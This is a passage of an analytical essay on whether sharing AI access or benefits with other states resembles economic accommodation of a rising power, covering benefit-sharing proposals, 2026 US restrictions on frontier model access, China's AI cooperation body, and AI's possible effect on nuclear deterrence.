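The leader could avoid some of these wars by giving up its ability to impose a blockade, but in the model it considers this only if the rival is not catching up too fast. Before 1914, Germany was growing rapidly and importing more and more food and raw materials, mostly by sea. Bonfatti and O'Rourke think Britain could not have considered giving up its naval advantage in those circumstances, although they do not claim that this caused the First World War.

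Bonfatti and O'Rourke warn about accommodation as well as containment. Under defensive accommodation, open trade lets China grow but also makes it depend on sea routes that the American navy could close. In a shorter summary of their work, they conclude that the worry should be China's vulnerability rather than America's.

### Nuclear weapons and the Cold War controls

Neither Japan nor the United States had nuclear weapons in 1941. In the worked example, peace can waste at most 100, so no challenger would start a war if the two sides' combined losses from it exceeded 100. The losses from a nuclear war would be far greater than anything a country could gain from better access to markets. Monteiro and Debs accept this, and list nuclear weapons as one of two changes since 1945 that have made war between great powers less likely.

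A contained nuclear power might still start a limited war. If its leaders thought such a war would cost only 40, the example would work as before, so the danger would again depend on how likely they thought escalation was.

The Cold War, the longest test of economic containment, is evidence against the view that containment usually leads to war. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep weapons and advanced technology from communist countries. The Soviet Union built a huge military but never attacked the United States over these controls.

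Monteiro and Debs offer two explanations besides nuclear weapons. The two blocs traded little, so neither could hurt the other much by trading less, and each controlled large markets and resources of its own. Bonfatti and O'Rourke similarly describe the Soviet Union as too vast and rich in raw materials to blockade. The controls could delay Soviet computers, but they could not stop the Soviet navy from operating, as the oil embargo threatened to do to Japan's.

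These explanations are plausible, but they make the Cold War weak evidence about China. The Soviet Union had both a nuclear arsenal and its own raw materials, and either could explain its restraint. China has a nuclear arsenal but depends much more on foreign markets and seaborne imports. If self-sufficiency kept the peace, containing China is riskier than containing the Soviet Union was.

### Why trade rules lower the risk

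Monteiro and Debs also credit the growth of trade institutions such as the World Trade Organization with reducing the risk of war. A dominant state that belongs to one has more to lose by singling out a weaker member, which limits how much it can take from that member.

In the two-period example, such limits make no difference because the challenger can foresee any extra tariff, and the dominant state must make a correspondingly better offer at the start to avoid war. The limits matter when the two states deal with each other indefinitely, because each can then reward or punish the other for past behaviour. If both care enough about the future, they may be able to keep the peace while the challenger invests the full 100 every period.

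The main threat to this arrangement is that the dominant state might hold back the challenger's growth now so that it faces a weaker opponent later. With a prize of 100 and a war cost of 20 in each period, the arrangement can survive only if holding the challenger back would lower its chance of winning by no more than 0.2. If the dominant state could use tariffs and embargoes to cut that chance from 0.6 to 0.3, it would be too tempted to do so for the arrangement to survive. If trade rules kept the fall to 0.1, peace with full investment would be possible.

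Monteiro and Debs acknowledge that an institution would make the problem worse if it helped the dominant state organise others to exclude a country. CoCom was such an institution. When rich countries coordinate their export controls, each has more power over the excluded state than it would have alone.

A 2018 paper concluded that trade would remain a force for peace between the United States and China as long as basic features of the relationship, including China's WTO membership, stayed in place. That same year, Washington raised tariffs on many Chinese goods even though both countries were WTO members. The WTO may have made the tariffs more costly, but it did not prevent them, and China now has less reason to rely on its protection.

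The theory also suggests a remedy that Washington would like much less, which is to let a challenger have its own sphere of economic influence so that its growth is harder to hold back. Monteiro and Debs think this helps explain why the rising United States did not fight Britain in the late nineteenth century, because it already had such a sphere in the Americas. For China, this would mean the United States accepting Chinese economic leadership in much of Asia, which could weaken the alliances that defensive accommodation is supposed to protect.

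## Proposals to share AI access or benefits with other states

Monteiro and Debs argued that a weaker state may fight because it expects a stronger one to take most of what it produces. Some AI proposals try to prevent a similar fear by having the countries that lead in AI promise others a share of the technology or its profits, usually in return for something. Whether or not such a promise counts as accommodation, it works only if the other side believes it.

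The fullest survey of these ideas is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. It defines "benefit sharing" as efforts to speed up other countries' access to AI's benefits, economic or otherwise. A leading country could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns.

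### What a country could share

Developers need computing power (compute), data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods to build an advanced AI system. A country that receives these resources can make systems suited to its own languages, farms or hospitals. Governments could set up a joint pool of compute, much as European states share the physics laboratory CERN, or pay for developers in poor countries to rent it. But each resource is of little use without the others. A country that receives chips also needs engineers to use them, and only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reported to have stayed there in 2022.

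Sharing a finished system saves the recipient the cost of building one. Usually the provider keeps the model on its own computers and people use it over the internet (hosted access), so the provider can watch for misuse and refuse customers. Some developers instead publish the model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since the recipient can spend it on AI or on other needs, such as clean water. Under a 2019 proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of the world's economic output. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, initially did something similar by capping its investors' returns and assigning anything above the cap to a non-profit. By early 2025, it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to attract investors.

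| What the recipient gets | What it can do afterwards | What the giver can take back | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Train and run its own systems | Little, unless the chips contain remote controls | The recipient builds weapons or dangerous systems |
| Rented compute | The same, within the giver's limits | All future use | The recipient hides what it is training |
| Data, skills and training methods | Build an AI industry | Nothing already learned | A rival catches up |
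| Hosted access | Use the system and build products on it | Everything, at once | Hackers get past the safeguards |
| Downloadable models | Run and modify them indefinitely | Nothing | Users remove the safeguards |
| Money | Buy whatever it needs | Future payments | Officials steal it or spend it on arms |

When a state keeps control over the AI it shares, the recipient risks losing access. A country that runs its tax office on a model hosted by a foreign provider would struggle to run it if the provider cut off access, whereas it could keep using a downloaded model after a dispute. Recipients therefore have the least reason to rely on the forms of sharing that leading states find safest.

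### What the giver wants in return

Some advocates of sharing AI want development for its own sake. The United Nations' AI Advisory Body has called for sharing to help poorer countries grow and to give them more control over the technology they use. Dennis and colleagues describe several other motives that leading states have for sharing.

One aim of sharing AI access or benefits is to win other states' consent to safety rules. A country with a small AI industry may refuse rules that could hold that industry back, unless joining brings it something valuable. The model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries willing to use it peacefully.

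Leading states also want partners against a rival. The United States cannot keep advanced chips from China without help from Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are important to the chip supply chain. It might share AI benefits to keep the support of such countries. Trump administration officials have supported spreading American AI abroad to limit rivals' influence in emerging markets. Doing so would also win customers for American companies.

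A third aim is to discourage other countries from racing to build powerful systems, since developers in a hurry may neglect safety. Suppose the winner of a race gains 100, the loser gains nothing, and each side gives up 20 to take part. A lagging state with a 0.3 chance of winning expects 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, so it joins. The leader can keep it out by promising more than 10 on condition that it does not take part.

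If the leader promised to share with the lagging state whether or not it had raced, the lagging state could race and still receive a share if it lost. The leader would then have to promise more than 33 to keep it out of the race.

Sharing technology can also give the other state more reason to race. If the technology raises that state's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5, racing becomes worth 30 to it, and a promise of 15 that would have been enough before is now too small. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models of AI competition that show the same risk. Sharing money or a finished medical tool is much less likely to have this effect than sharing chips or training methods.

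In this example, the leader also delivers what it promised only after it has won, when it no longer needs the other state's restraint. This is the commitment problem again, and promising more does not solve it, because a larger promise is also more tempting to break.

### Plans that join a lead to an offer

In 2024 two well-known writers on AI proposed that the United States and its allies get well ahead in AI and then share its benefits. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, set out his version that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, deny or delay its adversaries' access to them, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped that eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would find it better to stop competing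 and accept the same bargain.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published *Situational Awareness* four months earlier. He wanted the United States to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with a few close allies. They would share its peaceful uses with a wider group of countries, including non-democracies, and promise not to use it against them. In exchange, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. He proposed making China an offer only once it was clear that China would lose the race. The United States would then share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on the spread of the technology.

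Both plans make the offer to the chief rival when it is hardest to believe, because a coalition with overwhelming superiority could break its promise with almost no consequences. The rival would also have a motive to attack preventively before then, for instance by striking data centres. Aschenbrenner worried about such attacks and hoped a deal would prevent them, but the deal would have to come before the rival felt cornered. An earlier offer would be easier to trust, because the rival could still restart its own programme if the coalition cheated, but for the same reason the coalition would probably have to concede more.

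*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a more institutional version. Each country would first regulate the largest training runs on its territory. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would check that these rules were good enough and promote research and the sharing of benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in a joint project with companies, and later seek agreements with adversaries.

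Access to chips is the main reward at every stage. Belfield thinks this can work because few companies make chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas the nuclear goods that governments control have six to fifty-nine. He adds that the case would be much weaker if developers found ways to make powerful systems with less compute, and that it would also weaken if an excluded country learned to make enough good chips of its own.

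His plan improves on the 2024 essays in one way, because a published standard and an outside inspector make it easier to see who has broken the bargain. But the United States would still have great influence over the chips, so even a country that passed every inspection would have to trust Washington not to find another reason to refuse it.

### Friends, poor countries and the chief rival

An ally can offer a leading state much in return for AI access, such as chipmaking machines, scientists or help enforcing export controls. A poor country usually has less to trade, but it is also unlikely to become a military competitor, so a leading state can give it money, internet connections or cheap AI access at little strategic risk. In 2024, the United States announced $100 million for such support as part of a partnership with developing countries.

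Offers to the chief rival are rarer and much vaguer. Dennis and colleagues mainly discuss them for a future in which the United States has become extremely dominant in AI. It might then share with competing states on strict conditions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would be protected. At the start of 2025, even the ordinary products, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, were officially unavailable in China.

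The United States has set a modest precedent for sharing with a rival by giving other governments, including China's, tracking data that helps them prevent satellite collisions. The United States benefits too, because debris from a Chinese satellite could destroy an American one. Sharing AI tools that detect new diseases or fix software vulnerabilities might similarly benefit both sides, though tools that find vulnerabilities can also help attackers.

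### American rules on foreign access in 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly hosted access can end. Anthropic had recently released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Mythos 5 was especially good at finding flaws in software. On 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

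Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it called the weakness minor. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Less than two years after Amodei proposed sharing AI with friendly countries, his company had to cut off access for both friendly and rival countries.

Before the order, selected organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems. Allies complained about the order almost at once. Within days, leaders at the G7 summit were discussing access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

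Two weeks after the order, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The company called this a temporary step toward wider release and said it should not become the long-term default. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order allowing the government to examine the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, though participation was officially voluntary.

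By July, however, the administration was deciding which companies and organisations got the newest models from both developers, according to a CNBC report cited by Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Few people outside the government seemed to know how it chose them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies eager to join a programme whose membership was unclear.

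The US government later relaxed its position toward at least one ally. It had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, access to new models before release. It dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain sought early access for testing, which is narrower than a share in the models' commercial or military benefits.

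The US government still wants foreigners to use American AI. When BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips in November, it repeated that the United States was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes (BIS 2026). The events of 2026 suggest that US policy is to sell AI widely while keeping the power to withhold the newest and most dangerous systems. That may be sensible for security, but it is a poor basis for asking another country to give up its own AI programme.

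### What China offers

China has presented itself as the country that shares AI with others. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it named shared benefits as a basic principle and promised poorer countries help with infrastructure and access to AI products. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. China offered to provide training, conduct joint research and share open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

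On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and the organisation operates outside the UN, according to Caixin Global (2026). Xi Jinping said AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*). The Chinese state media outlet CGTN (2026) described the project as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

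Eight more countries soon joined WAICO, but in August it was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The signatures show that many governments want a source of AI besides the United States, but they are little evidence of how much compute or money China will provide.

Downloadable models are the strongest part of China's offer because China cannot withdraw them once they have been downloaded. That would appeal to a ministry that had lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June. The ministry would still depend on Chinese developers for new versions, which they could stop publishing.

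The two countries' policies can also push others in the same direction. In November the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Brazil and three other countries, because it feared chips sent there would end up elsewhere (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Indonesia and Brazil had both joined China's organisation that summer. Even if the licences are justified, they give both countries a reason to value a second supplier.

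### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues raise five difficulties with benefit sharing. One is that sharing may be redundant, because markets already spread AI quickly. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's free Llama models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models was falling fast.

The best argument for sharing AI is that markets leave out people who cannot pay for it or get online. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. In early 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries. Cheaper models will shrink this gap, but they won't provide internet access. The wide availability of AI is a more serious problem when sharing is used as a bargaining tool, because no government will accept burdensome safety rules in return for something it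 can already download. Only scarce goods, such as advanced chips or the newest models, give the state offering them much bargaining power.

Benefit sharing may also be intractable because governments or companies would have to pay for it. Rich countries have long aimed to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but only five of thirty-one exceeded that target in 2023. AI companies answer to shareholders, and OpenAI's plan to drop its cap on investor returns suggests that companies may abandon promises to give away future profits before they earn them.

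Supporters can reply that some kinds of sharing benefit the giver, as when cheap export loans win customers for American companies. But the US export bank approved less than $8 million for AI purchases by poorer countries between January 2020 and September 2023, so self-interest has not yet led to much sharing. Internet cables and tools for particular jobs, such as spotting crop disease, look more achievable than a worldwide share of AI profits, and they need no new treaty.

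The risk of misuse is harder to address. A shared system might help somebody build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and if more developers could compete at the frontier, all of them might feel pressure to cut safety tests. Dennis and colleagues suggest keeping the most capable models on the provider's computers, checking what customers do with rented compute, and sharing narrow tools first. These measures reduce the danger but cannot remove it. Anthropic, which spent weeks testing Fable 5 with outside experts, says no developer can currently make safeguards that are impossible to bypass. The case for caution is strongest for downloadable models, because nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous.

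Strategic concerns can also block sharing. Leading states are least willing to share a technology when it matters most to their power, which is also when other countries most want it. Leaving out the abilities that matter for war may solve this for a tool that reads X-rays, but a general model that writes good software can also be used to attack software. A better reply is that sharing sometimes serves the leading state's own strategic interests. If it wants allies to enforce its export controls, it has to give them some reason to do so, and it may lose them to a competitor if it offers nothing.

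The last difficulty is that a leading state could use sharing to coerce others. It could let them come to depend on its AI and then threaten to withdraw it, or restrict a technology that would have spread anyway and demand concessions for lifting the restriction. Even sincere safety conditions can entrench an unequal arrangement, as many non-nuclear states believe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect sharing, if it continues as it is now, to strengthen the United States and China rather than the recipient countries. They point out that poorer countries have often supplied genetic material for medical research without getting the resulting medicines.

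Dennis and colleagues answer that recipients should help design the schemes, and that givers should accept some way of being held to their promises. That is fair, but a leading state has little reason to agree unless recipients have something it wants. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India has this leverage because it is OpenAI's second-largest market, and could use it to demand the means to build advanced systems at home. Smaller countries might bargain together, or play American and Chinese suppliers off against each other while both compete for their business.

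## How far sharing AI resembles tolerating economic growth

A country that shares AI, like one that tolerates a rival's growth, leaves somebody else richer, partly in the hope of avoiding a dangerous contest. The two policies differ in what the country gives up, what the other side can keep, and how quickly a mistake becomes serious. These differences also depend on whether the country shares the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money, the three forms that Dennis and colleagues distinguish.

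### Staying out of the way and handing things over

A government accommodates a rising power economically by not interfering with trade, which companies carry on for profit. The nearest AI equivalent is to leave chips and models on open sale, without special licences or subsidies. Benefit sharing goes further, because somebody has to pay for the compute, run the servers or send the money, and has to keep deciding to do so.

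Open trade is harder to end than a gift, which lapses if nobody renews it. To stop trade, a government has to impose a tariff or a ban, and the companies that profit from the trade will resist. But even when AI is sold openly, it is easier to withhold than toys or steel, because so few companies make the leading chips and models. In June 2026, a single American order cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models.

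The terms of the bargains also differ. China had to open its market to join the World Trade Organization, but it did not have to stop making steel or computers. Amodei and Aschenbrenner would keep the best chips from China while offering it AI's benefits if it gave up the contest. That is closer to containment with compensation than to accommodation. By Monteiro's reasoning, the compensation would calm a rival only if the rival's leaders could rely on it for future growth.

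| | Tolerating growth through trade | Leaving AI on open sale | Sharing AI by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leading country does | Allows trade and investment | Allows exports | Provides AI or pays for it |
| What it wants from a rival | Access to the rival's market | The purchase price | Often safety rules, or an end to the rival's most advanced work |
| What the other country keeps after a break | Factories, skills and savings | Chips and downloaded models it already has | Almost everything or almost nothing, depending on the form |
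| How soon a break hurts | Over months or years | At once for hosted models, later for chips | At once for hosted models, later for chips and money |

### What the recipient keeps

Trade with America helped China build factories and train workers, and both stayed in China when America raised tariffs. A country with hosted access to AI would keep much less if that access were cut off.

Suppose AI adds 30 to an economy that would otherwise produce 100, and the country's supplier then cuts it off. If the country had bought chips and trained its own engineers, it might keep 25 of the 30, at least until the chips wore out. If it had relied on hosted models, it might keep only 5, from software it had already written and medicines it had already found. Its output could even fall below 100 if it had let its own developers go, as in Copeland's example of a country that specialises and then loses its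 trading partner.

A cautious leading country would prefer to provide hosted access, because a recipient that turned hostile would have only 5 extra to draw on. The recipient would prefer the chips, because a break would cost it only 5 instead of 25. No choice of technology can satisfy both, since the recipient could use whatever it kept after a break against the giver. Hosted access therefore gives a rival less lasting power than trade did and, for the same reason, less cause to feel secure.

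### Two promises that are hard to believe

A country that shares AI has to convince the recipient that it will not withdraw its help or later use its lead to dominate. Patell and Guest (2026) study a more extreme version of this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not destroy them as states, even if AI made that easy.

A promise made today to share AI has to hold in a future where the United States may be too strong for any penalty to hurt it. Different people may be in charge by then, or power may have changed the current leaders.

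Generosity does little to solve this. Suppose a restrained American government values avoiding an attack until it has its lead at 100, and an aggressive one, which plans to exploit the lead, values it at 500. Either would spend 50 on cheap AI for its rivals, so its rivals can't tell from the spending which kind of government they face. Patell and Guest make this argument about any cost a state bears regardless of what it does later. AI access that a country has already given away is such a cost.

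They see more promise in costs that a state can recover by keeping its word. For example, the United States could put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. But the deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from cheating, which could be enormous.

But rivals may not need complete reassurance. Suppose China's leaders see a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone such an advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 percent chance that it would then try to destroy their state. The chance of all three is 10 percent. If they would attack only when that chance exceeded 7 percent, lowering the 40 percent to 20 percent would reduce the total to 5 percent, and they would not attack. Patell and Guest think this kind of partial reassurance is much more achievable than a guarantee.

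The recipient also has to make a believable promise not to turn its gains into arms. Outsiders can estimate how much of its wealth China spends on its military, but they would find it much harder to tell what a data centre was being used for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

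Hosted access protects best against the recipient breaking its promise, while downloadable models protect best against the giver breaking its own. Money may offer the best compromise. A leading country could pay several years of instalments into a neutral account, which would make it hard to back out. The account's managers could stop paying a recipient that broke the terms, though nobody could recover money it had already spent on, for example, missiles.

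### Whether AI could make nuclear weapons obsolete

Monteiro's case for accommodation depends on nuclear weapons. In Wohlforth and colleagues' roundtable, he said that his basic logic would survive even if technology made nuclear weapons obsolete. That may be so, but his advice to Washington would be weaker. If nuclear weapons stopped protecting anyone, other states would again have reason to match American forces, and the wealth they had gained under accommodation would help them do it. If AI let only the United States disarm its rivals, Washington would no longer need their restraint, and they would have strong reason to stop the United States before it gained that ability.

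In November 2025, Luisa Rodriguez asked two national security specialists, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, about the question on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They described three ways to defeat a nuclear arsenal. An attacker could destroy every weapon at once, cut the links between leaders and launchers, or build missile defences that stopped whatever survived.

They doubt that AI will soon do any of these reliably enough. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response, and the commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

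A disarming strike on a large force is likely to succeed only if the attacker is almost certain to destroy each target. Suppose a country has 100 submarines and mobile launchers, and AI lets an attacker destroy each with 99 percent reliability. If the failures are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the attacker would need about 99.95 percent reliability against each one. James Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, adds that nobody could test such an attack in advance.

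Fearon also thinks a threatened state could respond in many ways, even without advanced AI. It could add decoys, move its weapons at random, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, and hide them there. He concludes that even massive AI-driven growth would give a country no meaningful advantage in taking territory from a nuclear-armed opponent. If he is right, a rival that grew rich through AI would be no greater threat to America's survival than one that grew rich through trade.

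By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware roughly tenfold. A leading country could then afford constellations of satellites to look for submarines and mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

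In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so defence costs ten times as much as attack. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the lagging country still paid $1 million for each missile, defence would be cheaper than attack. But that would require a hundredfold cut, and the tenfold cut he forecasts would only make the two weapons cost the same. Cheaper hardware also does not solve Fearon's testing problem, and interceptors in space cannot stop a bomb hidden in a shipping container.

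He is more persuasive about timing, since a country behind in AI might be unable to build countermeasures fast enough. Even an imperfect strike may matter. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute between scholars and American planners on this point. The scholars think that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal achieves little, because the rest would still devastate the attacker, while the planners see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Chinese leaders who knew of the planners' view could start to worry long before a perfect strike was possible.

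On balance, Fearon, Lalwani and Winter-Levy have the better argument, and Monteiro's premise about nuclear weapons probably still holds. But nuclear weapons protect states from conquest, not from every loss. Fearon himself says that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. AI resources that helped a rival do that could seriously harm the United States, even if nuclear deterrence held.

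### Whether fear of AI could start a war

Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues that leaders act on what they believe, and they may fear a disarming strike that no AI could carry out. Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, similarly concluded in discussing RAND's work that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

Researchers disagree about how likely an attack is. Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for judging the risk in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of the range of estimates and the work of AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks at the high end.

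In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival to stop its AI programme. The state's leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work, and bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country to prevent seemingly harmless research would be an extraordinary gamble. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

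A formal model from RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* has a worse outcome. In the model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes their relationship even less stable. This result depends on the model's payoffs, so it is better evidence of how a race could go wrong than of how likely that is.

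Sharing could reduce the danger by giving the lagging state something to lose. If its hospitals and companies depended on American models, an attack on American data centres would hurt its own economy. Mueller lists technology-sharing among the rewards that can make peace more attractive than an attack. But a government that feared for its nuclear arsenal would probably accept the economic damage, as Japan gave up hope of American trade when it attacked Pearl Harbor.

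Sharing chips and training methods would also shrink the lead that the lagging state fears, but a leading country has the strongest reasons to withhold these from its chief rival. Hosted access would not shrink the lead, because the provider would still control the models and could keep the best ones for itself.

The United States could reassure China more directly by preserving China's ability to retaliate, which would mean accepting a larger Chinese arsenal and limiting the satellites and interceptors that Pimpale describes. Horowitz (2026) judges that the more confident nuclear states are in their ability to strike back, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that let a war escalate at machine speed. This policy would not require sharing AI, but the United States would have to give up some hope of limiting the damage in a nuclear war. It is instead planning a missile shield, Golden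 Dome.

### Decades of growth and months of AI progress

American leaders had decades to watch China grow, argue about it and change their minds. They were still able to start raising tariffs 17 years after China joined the World Trade Organization. A large AI lead might appear much faster than China's economic growth did.

Winter-Levy says the danger depends on how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how quickly threatened states can adapt. If they adapt too slowly, a "window of vulnerability" opens. Rivals would probably notice if the United States filled the oceans with sensors, but they might not notice if AI became much better at analysing the data that American spies and satellites already collect.

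The historical record is somewhat reassuring. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well during parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. But it never tracked them well enough to make a disarming strike possible. The United States was also the only nuclear power for a few years and did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy expects testing, doctrine and bureaucracy to slow the military use of AI even after a sudden breakthrough.

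Speed also affects how a leading country can correct its mistakes. If it regrets hosting a model for a rival, it can end access that day, but if it regrets selling chips, the rival may already have used them during the few months that mattered most. A fast race would therefore push leading countries toward sharing they can revoke, when recipients would have the most reason to want something permanent.

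Leaders would find it much harder to put off responding to a threat that might arrive within a year than to the distant threats Edelstein studied. This would weaken one of the forces that helped accommodation work in the past.

Sarah Kreps argues that a fast race is not necessarily worse than a slow one. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, and that quicker, more open progress could make miscalculation less likely. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that racing makes developers cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right, hosted access could help a little, because a rival that can try the leader's public models has a better idea of what they can do. It would learn nothing about models that the leader kept secret.

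### What civilian nuclear aid led to

Many AI proposals are based on the same hope as Atoms for Peace. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined the effects of civilian nuclear aid. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, and used statistical models to test whether countries with more agreements were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

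Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced military threats, and more likely to succeed in building a bomb. By Fuhrmann's count, no country began a weapons programme between 1955 and 2000 without first receiving such help. He argued that it trained scientists, supplied materials and made a bomb look cheaper and more achievable. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

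Civilian nuclear help was common and most recipients never tried to build a bomb, so the count is weaker evidence against such help than it seems. Some governments may also have sought the help because they already wanted weapons, in which case the aid did not create the ambition.

Other scholars have challenged or narrowed the finding. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig traced the spread of nuclear weapons to a smaller set of transfers: bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that an energy programme draws foreign attention, which makes secret weapons work easier to detect, and gives the country more to lose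 from sanctions.

Miller studied energy programmes rather than aid agreements, so he did not directly refute Fuhrmann. Both could be right if training and research reactors make some governments more likely to seek nuclear weapons, while relying on foreign fuel for a network of power stations makes them less likely to.

Hosted AI is rather like imported reactor fuel, which is useful only while the supplier keeps delivering it, so Miller's point about sanctions should apply well to hosted access. Chips and training methods are more like an enrichment plant. Miller's point about detection applies less well to AI in general because, as Vaynman and Volpe note, nuclear work needs facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas military AI can look like civilian AI. If Fuhrmann is right about threats, the recipients most likely to misuse AI resources are those that expect a war.

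### How each form of sharing compares

Sharing chips, data and training methods is the form of AI sharing closest to tolerating economic growth, because it helps another country build an industry it can keep. For the same reason, it is both the most reassuring form of sharing and the most likely to strengthen a future opponent. The risk is often worth taking with allies and small countries, provided they can keep the technology from thieves and terrorists. With a chief rival, the case for sharing depends on Fearon being right that nuclear deterrence will survive. A government that agreed with Pimpale would be in a harder position, because withholding chips would widen the gap that might frighten its rival into attacking.

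Hosted access is the form of AI sharing that least resembles tolerating a rival's economic growth. It can improve people's lives and win customers, and the provider can guard against misuse, but no government can safely plan its growth around a service that a foreign power can end overnight. Leading countries should therefore not expect hosted access to persuade a rival to show restraint. Sharing downloadable models has benefits and dangers similar to those of sharing chips and training methods.

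Money resembles China's export income, without the factories and skills that came with it. A recipient would need time to turn money into military power, and the giver could make its promise more believable by paying in advance. This makes money the best of the three for compensating a country that accepts costly safety rules. But it would not reassure a government that feared for its nuclear arsenal. Rich countries may also never offer enough to change a major power's plans, since most of them miss their own foreign aid targets.

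## US limits on AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, American governments have argued over how many AI chips to let China have, and have tightened the limits, loosened them and tightened them again. Meanwhile, China has begun to turn down chips that the US government was willing to let it buy.

### From the first controls to the H200

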